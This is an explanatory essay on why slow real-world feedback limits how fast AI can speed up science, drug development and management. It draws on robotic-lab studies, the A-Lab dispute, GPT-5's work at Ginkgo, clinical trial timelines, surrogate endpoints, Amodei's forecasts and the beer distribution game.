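Design can be slow even when a robot does the rest. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an experiment into instructions for a robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*. PNNL built a group of AI agents called AutoLabs to write the instructions. The physical robot fully carried out two of five test experiments of increasing difficulty, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

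Robots help most obviously with preparation. PNNL estimates that its robot allows 5 to 10 times as many experiments as people could practically do by hand. Measurement and analysis are often quick as well. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic compounds, takes 9 minutes to mix its powders and 8 minutes to scan a product with X-rays, and software interprets the scan. Between these steps, each sample takes over two hours to warm to 300 °C, then gets hotter, stays at full temperature for four hours and cools down, and a faster robot would not shorten any of this.

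Experiments on cells take even longer. In a 2026 experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, robots grew each yeast culture for about 20 hours, according to *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian news report. Yeast takes roughly an hour and a half to divide even in good conditions, and an experimenter has to wait through several divisions to see an effect on growth.

Scientists can sometimes pick a faster reaction. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University that makes light-emitting crystals inside small flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, and used the results to adjust the recipe as it went. It can work this fast because the crystals form quickly and an instrument can measure their brightness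 straight away.

### The mobile robotic chemist

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example from the University of Liverpool, a robot that moved freely around a laboratory and did a researcher's work. The robot was used to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. A statistical search method chose each batch of mixtures from earlier results, adjusting ten variables.

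The robot performed 688 experiments in eight days. It handled samples 16 at a time, so it completed 43 rounds, one every four and a half hours on average. The group that built the robot reports that the best mixtures were six times as active as the starting ones.

People had already decided what to look for, which ingredients to allow and how to measure success. Within those limits, the robot could respond to its results dozens of times in just over a week.

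### The A-Lab and the dispute over its compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had the harder task of making 57 different compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) report in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of the compounds.

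The A-Lab did not work in fixed rounds. For each compound, it began with up to five recipes from a model trained on published recipes. If none gave a yield above 50%, another algorithm worked out which reactions had taken place and suggested new recipes that would avoid the unhelpful reactions. Each of the four furnaces held up to eight samples, so 353 recipes needed at least 45 furnace loads.

Recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36 compounds without this feedback, and the follow-up algorithm added the other six. The algorithm's record of past reactions also saved experiments, because when a new recipe formed the same intermediate products as an old one, the A-Lab could predict the outcome without heating the sample further.

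The short furnace time was a drawback for slow reactions, which affected 11 of the 17 compounds that the A-Lab failed to make. When people reground some of the samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more compounds formed.

The original paper claimed 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined these 41 and the two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. The calculations had assumed that each element sits in its own set of positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered versions. Leeman and colleagues thought this explained about two thirds of the claimed successes. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds fitted the X-ray pattern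 better than the target.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they intended "new" to mean new to the A-Lab's software, not to science. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data, and re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. Independent reviewers checked this re-analysis.

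The two sides still disagree about how well the software identified the A-Lab's products. They differ partly over definitions, since Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the right overall composition and crystal structure. By that definition, the A-Lab could have made 36 of its targets without discovering any new material.

The X-ray scan was a fast proxy that could guide a search for better recipes, but it couldn't always distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one, and it couldn't show whether anyone had made the compound before. A model trained to score well on the scan might have learned to rediscover known materials. The experiments took 17 days, but the correction came more than two years after the paper.

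### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In 2025, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Robots mixed them in plastic plates with 384 small wells, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each well had produced.

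Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds over six months:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Main changes by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | More reliable stock solutions |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | None reported |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract; web access, analysis tools and a paper on the previous best recipe |
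| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | None reported |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for selecting designs |

They give the total as 29,527 mixtures, although the six rounds add up to about 28,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the preprint's larger figures for the whole project, 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures.

The cheapest recipe made a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI and Ginkgo measured the new recipe themselves but used its inventors' published results for the older one, so differences between the laboratories, such as the quality of the cell extract, could account for some of the gain.

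It is also hard to tell how much GPT-5 learned from the experiments. Its results improved most in the fourth round, when it gained access to the web, better materials and a paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. But it had already suggested several of the ingredients that made that recipe cheap before it saw the paper.

People improved the feedback as well as the materials. At first, identical mixtures on the same plate often differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions and replaced others that formed solids. These changes reduced typical variation to 17% and cut the number of repeats needed by a factor of about 5.5.

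The plates were an imperfect proxy too. Mixtures generally produce much more protein in larger tubes, probably because they get more oxygen. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the plates' small wells. The recipe that did best in the wells produced 9% less protein in tubes than the cheapest one did. The experimenters had already selected these six as promising, so wells may still be a good way to reject bad recipes, but they were less useful for ranking the best ones.

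### A thousand experiments in ten rounds

Automated laboratories save time mainly by running experiments in parallel, which gives the learner fewer chances to use one result to choose the next experiment.

Suppose a laboratory has enough materials for 1,000 experiments, and each round of experiments takes a day no matter how many run at once. As with Karpathy's agent, 3% of experiments produce an improvement. For the table, suppose also that improvements from the same round can't be combined, so the learner keeps only one and builds on it in the next round.

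| Schedule | Calendar time | Chances to react | Average number of improvements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds of 1 | 1,000 days | 999 | 30 |
| 100 rounds of 10 | 100 days | 99 | 26 |
| 10 rounds of 100 | 10 days | 9 | 9.5 |
| 1 round of 1,000 | 1 day | 0 | 1 |

Ten rounds of 100 take ten days instead of nearly three years, but produce about a third of the improvements. Rounds of ten look like a better compromise here, because they take a tenth of the time and lose only four of the 30 improvements. If the learner could combine everything it found in a round, ten rounds of 100 would also produce about 30 improvements.

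Some questions can be answered with very little feedback. Suppose a biologist wants to find the temperature at which an enzyme stops working, and each round of tests takes a day. A single round of a hundred tests at evenly spaced temperatures narrows the range to about a hundredth of its original width. Testing one temperature at a time and halving the range after each result needs only seven tests to do the same, but takes a week. The parallel method uses more materials but saves time, which is worthwhile if the materials are cheap.

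### Thinking quickly and waiting for cells

An AI that thinks much faster than a person can shorten design and analysis, but not the time cells take to grow. In a hypothetical weekly cycle, a human team spends five days on design and analysis and 28 hours on handling and measurement, and the cells grow for 20 hours. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the cycle from a week to about two days. Robots that do the handling and measurement in four hours cut it to about one day. Making the AI and the robots instant would then save only about four more hours, because the cells would still need 20 hours to grow.

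The Ginkgo project was far from this limit. Six rounds of 20 hours would have taken five days if all the plates in a round had grown at the same time, but the project took six months. Even the last three rounds, which were faster, took about 20 days each. Some of the extra time went into buying ingredients, improving the cell extract and waiting for busy machines. Better organisation could therefore speed up this kind of work a great deal before biology became the main constraint.

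While the cells grow, an AI can work on other projects or plan the next round more carefully, which could partly make up for having fewer chances to react. The Chalmers system stored its hypotheses and results in a database, and *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* reports that the system detected when an earlier experiment had already covered a planned one.

But hypotheses are already easier to produce than to test. The Chalmers system generated 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids affect yeast under chemical stress. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the researchers chose to test hypotheses about only five of the 16 amino acids. With ten cultures for each condition, testing all 1,933 would take more than 19,000 cultures, even without controls. Some predictions were also wrong in ways that only an experiment could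 have revealed. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast more sensitive to high sugar concentrations, but lysine protected the cells. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Milad Abolhasani, a researcher at North Carolina State University, argued in *Science* in August 2026 that algorithms now propose ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

Waiting for laboratory results matters more if developers want to train a model on them than if the model only reads them. Smith and colleagues say their set-up produces enough data for reinforcement learning. It produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months, but in only six rounds. The thousand sequential updates Cotra described would take almost three years at one round a day, and 55 years at the pace of the project's last three rounds. All the main experiments also used the same protein, so a model trained on them might learn little about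 the rest of biology.

### AlphaFold and stored results

DeepMind could train AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, without waiting for new experiments because other people had already done them. Working out a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years, but by 2020 biologists had deposited about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. During training, AlphaFold predicted structures from proteins' amino acid sequences, and a program could immediately compare each prediction with the stored structure. In a 2020 contest on structures that had not yet been published, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

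The record had several unusual advantages. Every entry matches a protein's sequence to the positions of its atoms, in a format that a computer can read. Journals came to require researchers to deposit their structures publicly. Biologists had also collected huge numbers of protein sequences from different species. When two parts of a protein touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so comparing related sequences gives clues about the shape. And since 1994, the contest had given researchers a fair test that they couldn't pass by memorising known answers.

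The A-Lab's designers had a much less tidy record. They used software to extract 33,343 recipes from the text of 24,304 publications. This was enough to find a working recipe for most of the compounds the A-Lab made, but only 30% of the recipes it tried produced their target. Published papers mostly describe what worked, so a model's training data includes few of the failures that would show where a method stops working. Papers may also leave out details that affect the result, such as the fineness of the powder.

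Robotic laboratories can record failures and exact conditions automatically. In six months, Ginkgo's laboratory tested about one mixture for every five structures that the Protein Data Bank held in 2020. But the Protein Data Bank covers proteins from all kinds of organisms, whereas the Ginkgo data describe variations on one reaction. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see with a standard test. To build a record as useful as the Protein Data Bank was for AlphaFold, laboratories would have to run many kinds of experiment, including slow ones.

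## Developing a drug

Finding out whether a molecule helps sick people usually takes years, which is among the longest outcome delays in any industry. Robots and faster chips don't make patients respond sooner. By comparison, a robotic laboratory can measure within a day or so whether a change affected the growth of yeast.

### From target to approval

Development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, test versions of it in cells and animals, and choose one as the candidate for trials in people. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, getting from a target to a candidate typically takes three to five years.

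Clinical trials then have three phases. Phase I tests safety, usually in a small group of healthy volunteers. Phase II tests the drug in patients to find a suitable dose and look for early signs that it works. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, and regulators rely heavily on the result. The durations in the table come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The success rates come from IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, so they are less reliable.

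| Stage | Duration | Share that advance | Left of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | 47 |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | 13 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | 7 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | not given | not given |

The table's 7% is similar to the usual industry benchmark, a 10% success rate from phase I to approval. However, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, criticise the studies behind that benchmark for covering short periods and using biased methods.

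The stages add up to 10.5 years. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a shorter median of 8.3 years from the first human test to US approval, for 405 drugs approved between 2010 and 2020. The total may be higher because companies can overlap phases and because a few very slow drugs raise an average more than a median. Development has not become noticeably faster since. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues), a white paper from the research company IQVIA, reports a median of about 8 years for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding Covid-19 products.

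These medians describe only the drugs that succeeded. If failures take as long as successes in each phase, the average candidate's outcome is known after about four and a half years, because more than half fail in phase I. But phase I mostly shows whether people tolerate a molecule. To learn whether they chose the right target, developers usually have to wait until the end of phase II, almost six years after the first volunteer took the drug.

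### Where the years go

Regulatory review causes little of the delay in developing a drug. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs spent a median of 75 months in clinical development and 6 months in review. Brown and colleagues found that needing more than one round of review was associated with 1.8 extra years of development, so an AI that prepared better applications could still save some companies a lot of time. Regulators add more time through the trials they require before review.

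Recruiting patients often takes longer than planned. AI can help hospitals find eligible patients and help companies choose where to run a trial, but patients still have to agree to take part, and some diseases have few patients. Brown and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took 1.5 years longer than other drugs after adjusting for other factors, even though their trials are smaller. They suggest this is because patients are hard to find and researchers may have to work out how to measure an unfamiliar disease.

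Researchers then have to wait for the disease to run its course. Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, describes an extreme case in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). A drug for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, has to prevent fractures, but few patients break a bone in any given year, and their risk depends on falls and age as well as bone strength. Phase III trials of these drugs therefore typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

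How long such a trial takes depends strongly on how well the drug works. Suppose that 1% of untreated patients have a fracture each year and that half the patients in the trial receive the drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs roughly

31.4 / (ln *r*)²

fractures in total, where *r* is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it.

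| Reduction in fractures | Fractures needed | Length with 10,000 patients | Patients for a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 7 years | 23,000 |
| 30% | 247 | 2.9 years | 9,700 |
| 50% | 65 | 10 months | 2,900 |
| 80% | 12 | 2 to 3 months | 670 |

An AI that designed much more effective drugs could therefore shorten trials without making anyone's disease progress faster. The bottom rows are too optimistic, though, because the formula assumes the drug takes full effect on the first day. If a drug needs a year to strengthen bone, a ten-month trial would miss most of the benefit. A new drug also has less room to improve where a good treatment already exists.

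Safety testing sets a separate minimum. About 3,000 people have to take a drug to give researchers a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a harm appears only after five years, adding patients won't reveal it sooner. An AI might predict some of these effects from a molecule's structure, but regulators couldn't rely on its predictions until someone had compared them with what happened to patients.

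Covid-19 vaccines show how fast trials can be when conditions are good. Infections were frequent, the best vaccines prevented most of them, and volunteers were plentiful. According to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, two vaccines completed clinical development in eight months, compared with a median of 7.3 years for medicines against infectious diseases.

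### Rentosertib

AI has already shortened the stage before trials. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Untreated patients survive for a median of two to three years.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's software ranked possible targets. The software combined data from patients' tissue with maps of how genes interact and with text from papers, grants and trial records. The top candidate was TNIK, a protein that no one had studied as a target for this disease. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The early ones bound to it strongly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team made further versions before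 settling on the one now called rentosertib.

| Stage | Time | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | about 18 months, ending in February 2021 | none | One molecule chosen |
| Phase I | completed by early 2024 | 78 healthy volunteers in the main trial | Acceptable safety |
| Phase IIa | 12 weeks of treatment; results in 2024, published in 2025 | 71 patients in China | Better lung capacity at the highest daily dose |
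| Phase III | 52 weeks of treatment; first dose in September 2026 | 320 patients planned, at 47 centres in China | None yet |

The 18 months is shorter than the usual three to five years, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the figure comes from the company itself.

According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the phase IIa trial divided its patients into four groups of about 18, three on different doses and one on a placebo. Researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A change of about 80 millilitres is usually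 enough to matter to a patient. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that a few patients doing unusually well or badly could have changed the averages considerably. The trial was also mainly a test of safety, and it lasted only twelve weeks, a short time in a disease that progresses over years.

The phase III trial will test whether the benefit lasts. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase III "under favorable conditions", according to Insilico Medicine (2026). If he is right, rentosertib will reach the market in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the search for a target began. Even if the software had found the molecule instantly, the process would still have taken more than eight years.

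Biology accounts for little of this time. Each patient needs 12 weeks of treatment in phase IIa or 52 weeks in phase III, a total of 64 weeks if the two trials run one after the other. Recruitment, preparation, analysis and approval take up most of the rest. At least 20 months passed between the phase IIa results and the first phase III dose. As with Ginkgo's protein experiments, better organisation could save years before biology became the main constraint. But many steps depend on hospitals, investors and regulators as well as the company.

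### When a marker replaces the outcome

The main measure in rentosertib's phase III trial is the yearly decline in lung capacity, because measuring survival would take longer. Lung capacity matters to patients in itself, but when used as a proxy for survival, it is called a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate can save years of waiting, but a bad one can lead doctors to prescribe a drug that kills people.

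The best-known failure involved drugs for heart attack survivors. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, reasonably believing that they prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief by comparing the drugs with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats one of the drugs had already suppressed.

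After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had more than doubled the death rate in patients whose marker they had improved. The extra beats were a sign of heart damage, but suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could themselves cause dangerous rhythms.

Doctors could hardly have noticed this from their own patients. A doctor treating 20 patients for ten months would have seen, on average, about 1.7 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without. The heart monitor gave clear and rapid feedback that the treatment was working. An AI rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs.

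Surrogates have worked better in some cancers. Brown and colleagues found that osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, was the fastest of their 405, taking 984 days from its first human test to approval in November 2015. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted tumour shrinkage as evidence, on condition that the company confirm the benefit later. In a randomised trial, the cancer then took a median of 10.1 months to progress with osimertinib and 4.4 with chemotherapy, and the FDA granted full approval in 2017. Delayed progression is itself a surrogate for survival. Evidence of longer survival came in 2019, about four years after the first approval, when researchers reported that newly diagnosed patients lived for a median of 38.6 months with osimertinib, compared with 31.8 with older drugs of the same type.

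Brown and colleagues found that this kind of accelerated approval is associated with three years' less development time, partly because the slow trial is moved to after approval. Sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, took only 2.8 years because the FDA accepted tumour shrinkage in about 36% of patients as evidence for approval, but the company still had to run further trials to confirm that the drug helped patients.

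Good surrogates are hard to tell from bad ones in advance. Extra heartbeats did predict death, so an AI that searched medical records for correlations might have recommended them as a surrogate. Trials of several drugs that measured both the marker and the outcome provide stronger evidence, because they show whether drugs that improve one also improve the other. Those trials take years, though researchers can reuse old ones. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis. She blames scattered trial data, poor funding incentives and a slow regulatory process more than any scientific difficulty. AI could help analyse the data, but only if companies shared it.

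### Fifty years of biology in five

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects it to design experiments and direct people and robots to carry them out, as the head of a laboratory does.

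His argument starts from tools, such as gene editing and genome sequencing. He estimates that about one major discovery of this kind a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He gives several reasons:

- A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
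- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.
- Successful projects were often small and poorly funded.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

*Timelines of translational science* provides some support for this. It found a median of 36 years between the start of research on a technology and the first approved drug based on it. Trials began after 29 of those years, so most of the delay came before them, when intelligence can probably help more. But experiments took up some of that earlier time too. Biologists first saw the repeated DNA sequences of CRISPR in the 1980s and did not show that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. A cleverer scientist might have guessed this sooner, but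 would still have needed to test it.

Amodei accepts that intelligence has limits. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, some data don't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. Some minimum number of experiments must also be done in sequence, each building on the last. He is therefore "very skeptical" that AI could produce a century of progress in one year. He notes that researchers might double the human lifespan within the decade without knowing it, because the people they had treated would not yet have lived long enough.

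He argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need large trials to separate the benefit from chance and weigh it against side effects. He thinks highly effective drugs could go from start to finish in about a year, which would let a few attempts in sequence fit into his 5 to 10 years.

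Much of the medical part of his forecast depends on that one-year figure. At the present median of about eight years, a decade allows one complete attempt and the start of another. Researchers could test any number of drugs in parallel, but they couldn't use the final results of one generation to design the next. Discoveries in basic biology might still come as fast as he predicts, with the cures following later.

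Teslo mainly objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better molecules would fail less often, but researchers would still have to recruit patients, follow them for long enough and satisfy regulators. She again uses osteoporosis as evidence. Removing a rat's ovaries reproduces the disease well, so researchers can choose drugs reliably, and 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet the trials are still so long and expensive that only two candidates are in late-stage development.

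Teslo is right that greater confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. But a larger benefit does, as the fracture calculation shows, and Amodei predicts larger benefits as well as fewer failures. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, though she doesn't regard this as a general solution. So who is right depends partly on how many diseases will have treatments that good. For ageing and other conditions that develop over decades, even an excellent drug would need a trustworthy surrogate.

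Other critics doubt that AI could find such drugs quickly. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* includes the argument that ideas for treating diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's are already easy to propose. Without laboratory models that predict what will happen in people, researchers need human trials to identify the few good ideas, and most of those trials fail. Niko McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that scientists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium without trying it. He thinks they will need faster experiments and better measurements before anyone can build a reliable simulation of a cell.

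Amodei expects AI to invent some of those measurements. In a reply to Teslo published by Asimov Press, a reader defends Amodei with the example of John von Neumann, a mathematician who never discovered a drug but helped develop the computers that later drug researchers used. The reader argues that the slowness of today's trials matters less if a century's worth of new tools is about to arrive. This is possible, but researchers would first need to check each new substitute for a human trial against human trials.

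Amodei has since put more weight on institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline and warns that, without reform, AI "will simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity, simulated control groups and new surrogates. Teslo also wants better surrogates, and she recommends Australia's system for early trials, where most studies need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

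### Learning from trials

A long trial delays discovery but requires little computation from the AI that designed the drug. Suppose the AI did 1,000 hours of work at human speed on each of 4,400 drug candidates. That is about 500 years of running time. A thousand copies could finish the work in six months, then stop while the trials ran. If each generation of drugs had to build on the final results of the one before, twelve generations would take 96 years with eight-year trials and 12 years with one-year trials.

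The 4,400 is also a rough estimate of how many candidates the industry tested to get the 440 new drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, assuming a 10% success rate. That is a small training set compared with the 170,000 protein structures available to AlphaFold. But a trial can provide much more data than whether the drug worked, since researchers may measure each patient's blood, organs and symptoms many times. Teslo thinks small, early trials are especially valuable for this reason, and that AI won't be able to predict the results of late trials with near certainty until it has far more human data from early ones. Her proposed reforms would therefore help train the models as well as test the drugs developed with them.

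Companies can also use old results to avoid waiting for new ones. Ren and colleagues trained their target-finding software on data published before a certain date, then checked whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up afterwards. This gives immediate feedback on predictions that would otherwise take years to check. But a company's interest in a target is another proxy for whether a drug will work, and about nine in ten drugs that companies take into trials fail.

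## Managing a company

A company that enters a new market can't compare itself with a copy that stayed out, whereas a drug trial, though it takes years, compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. The company's results arrive late, mixed with the effects of its other decisions, its competitors' decisions and the state of the economy. Even in laboratory experiments, which leave out most of these complications, people manage simulated companies badly when decisions take only a few weeks to have an effect.

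### The beer game

The best-known of these experiments is the beer distribution game, a board game MIT developed to teach management students. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987 working paper; journal article 1989) analysed games played by students and business executives.

Four players run a supply chain that consists of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each simulated week, every player does the following:

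1. Receive the beer ordered several weeks earlier.
2. Ship as much as possible of what the customer has ordered.
3. Record how much beer is left, or how many orders remain unfilled.
4. Order more beer from the next player up the chain (the factory brews it instead).

Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case ordered but not delivered costs $1. The team tries to keep its total costs low, but the players aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys. An order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive.

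The public bought four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards. Nothing else changed, but the players' orders rose and fell in waves about 21 weeks long. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what the public was buying. Players typically fell behind by as many as 35 cases, then accumulated about 40 after they no longer needed them.

The game is too complex for anyone to calculate the perfect strategy. Sterman instead simulated a simple ordering rule with many different settings, gave it only the information that players had, and used the cheapest result as a benchmark. The teams' costs averaged ten times as much. The rule was

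order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on the way),

with a minimum of zero. Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the beer already on the way that the player takes into account. Both are 1 in the benchmark. When Sterman fitted the rule to the players' actual orders, β averaged only 0.34. They behaved as if they had forgotten about two thirds of what they had ordered. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

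A made-up example shows why the delay matters. A shop sells 8 cases of beer every week, has 12 fewer in stock than it wants, and waits three weeks for each order. Two managers each try to close the whole gap at once, but only the second counts the beer already on order.

| Week | Stock, ignoring beer on the way | New order | Stock, counting beer on the way | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 short | 20 | 12 short | 20 |
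| 2 | 12 short | 20 | 12 short | 8 |
| 3 | 12 short | 20 | 12 short | 8 |
| 4 | on target | 8 | on target | 8 |
| 6 | 24 over | 0 | on target | 8 |
| 12 | 16 short | 24 | on target | 8 |
| 17 | 32 over | 0 | on target | 8 |

The first manager orders the missing 12 cases three times before any arrive, then stops ordering for so long that the shop runs short again. The swings get larger even though sales never change. If orders arrived immediately, both managers would do equally well. In the beer game, each player's orders are the next player's demand, so the swings also grow along the chain.

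Afterwards, most players blamed customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they usually drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and many said they needed better forecasts. A perfect forecast would not have helped players who ignored the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Each player had made more than 30 decisions but had seen fewer than two complete waves, which gave them little evidence about what caused the waves.

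Real managers know what they have ordered, as Sterman acknowledges, but often not what their competitors have ordered. For example, several developers may respond to the same shortage of offices by each starting a building without knowing about the others, and the surplus appears only when the buildings are finished.

It is less clear how much the length of the delay matters. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) found that people did worse when their decisions had stronger effects on later conditions, but could not show that longer delays worsened their performance. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) belongs to a line of research in which people often did worse than simple rules, especially when their decisions had delayed and indirect effects. In a later game about managing growth, adding a delay lowered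 scores, but lengthening it did not reliably lower them further.

Practice has limited benefits. In an experiment in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people managed a simulated market repeatedly, under good conditions for learning. Their average results improved, but complex feedback harmed their performance just as much after practice, and they gained little insight into how the market worked. People can also recognise complications but be unable to deal with them, as happened in an inventory experiment in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), whether participants saw their results as graphs or tables.

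### Faster feedback in Indian textile plants

Much of a company's daily work gives quicker feedback than this. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested whether better everyday management would pay off in 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. The firms were 20 years old on average. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that checking and mending faulty cloth took up 19% of the factories' labour before the trial.

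The firms already had much of the information they needed. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that 93% of the plants chosen for full treatment kept records of defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to act on them.

Consultants spent a month studying each plant in the trial and recommended changes from a list of 38 standard practices, such as holding daily quality meetings and tracking yarn stocks. They then spent four more months in a randomly chosen group of plants, helping managers make the changes. Use of the practices rose by 38 percentage points in these plants, compared with 12 points in the control plants.

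Output rose 9.4% relative to the control group, and productivity (output relative to labour, materials and other inputs) rose 16.6%. According to Innovation Growth Lab, defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Bloom and colleagues estimated that annual profits rose by $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling. At full price, the consulting would have cost about $250,000 per plant, which the extra profit would have covered in around nine months.

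Quick results also helped persuade the owners. Many were sceptical, so the consultants often tried the easiest changes in one part of a factory first. When quality improved there, the firm extended the changes and moved on to harder ones.

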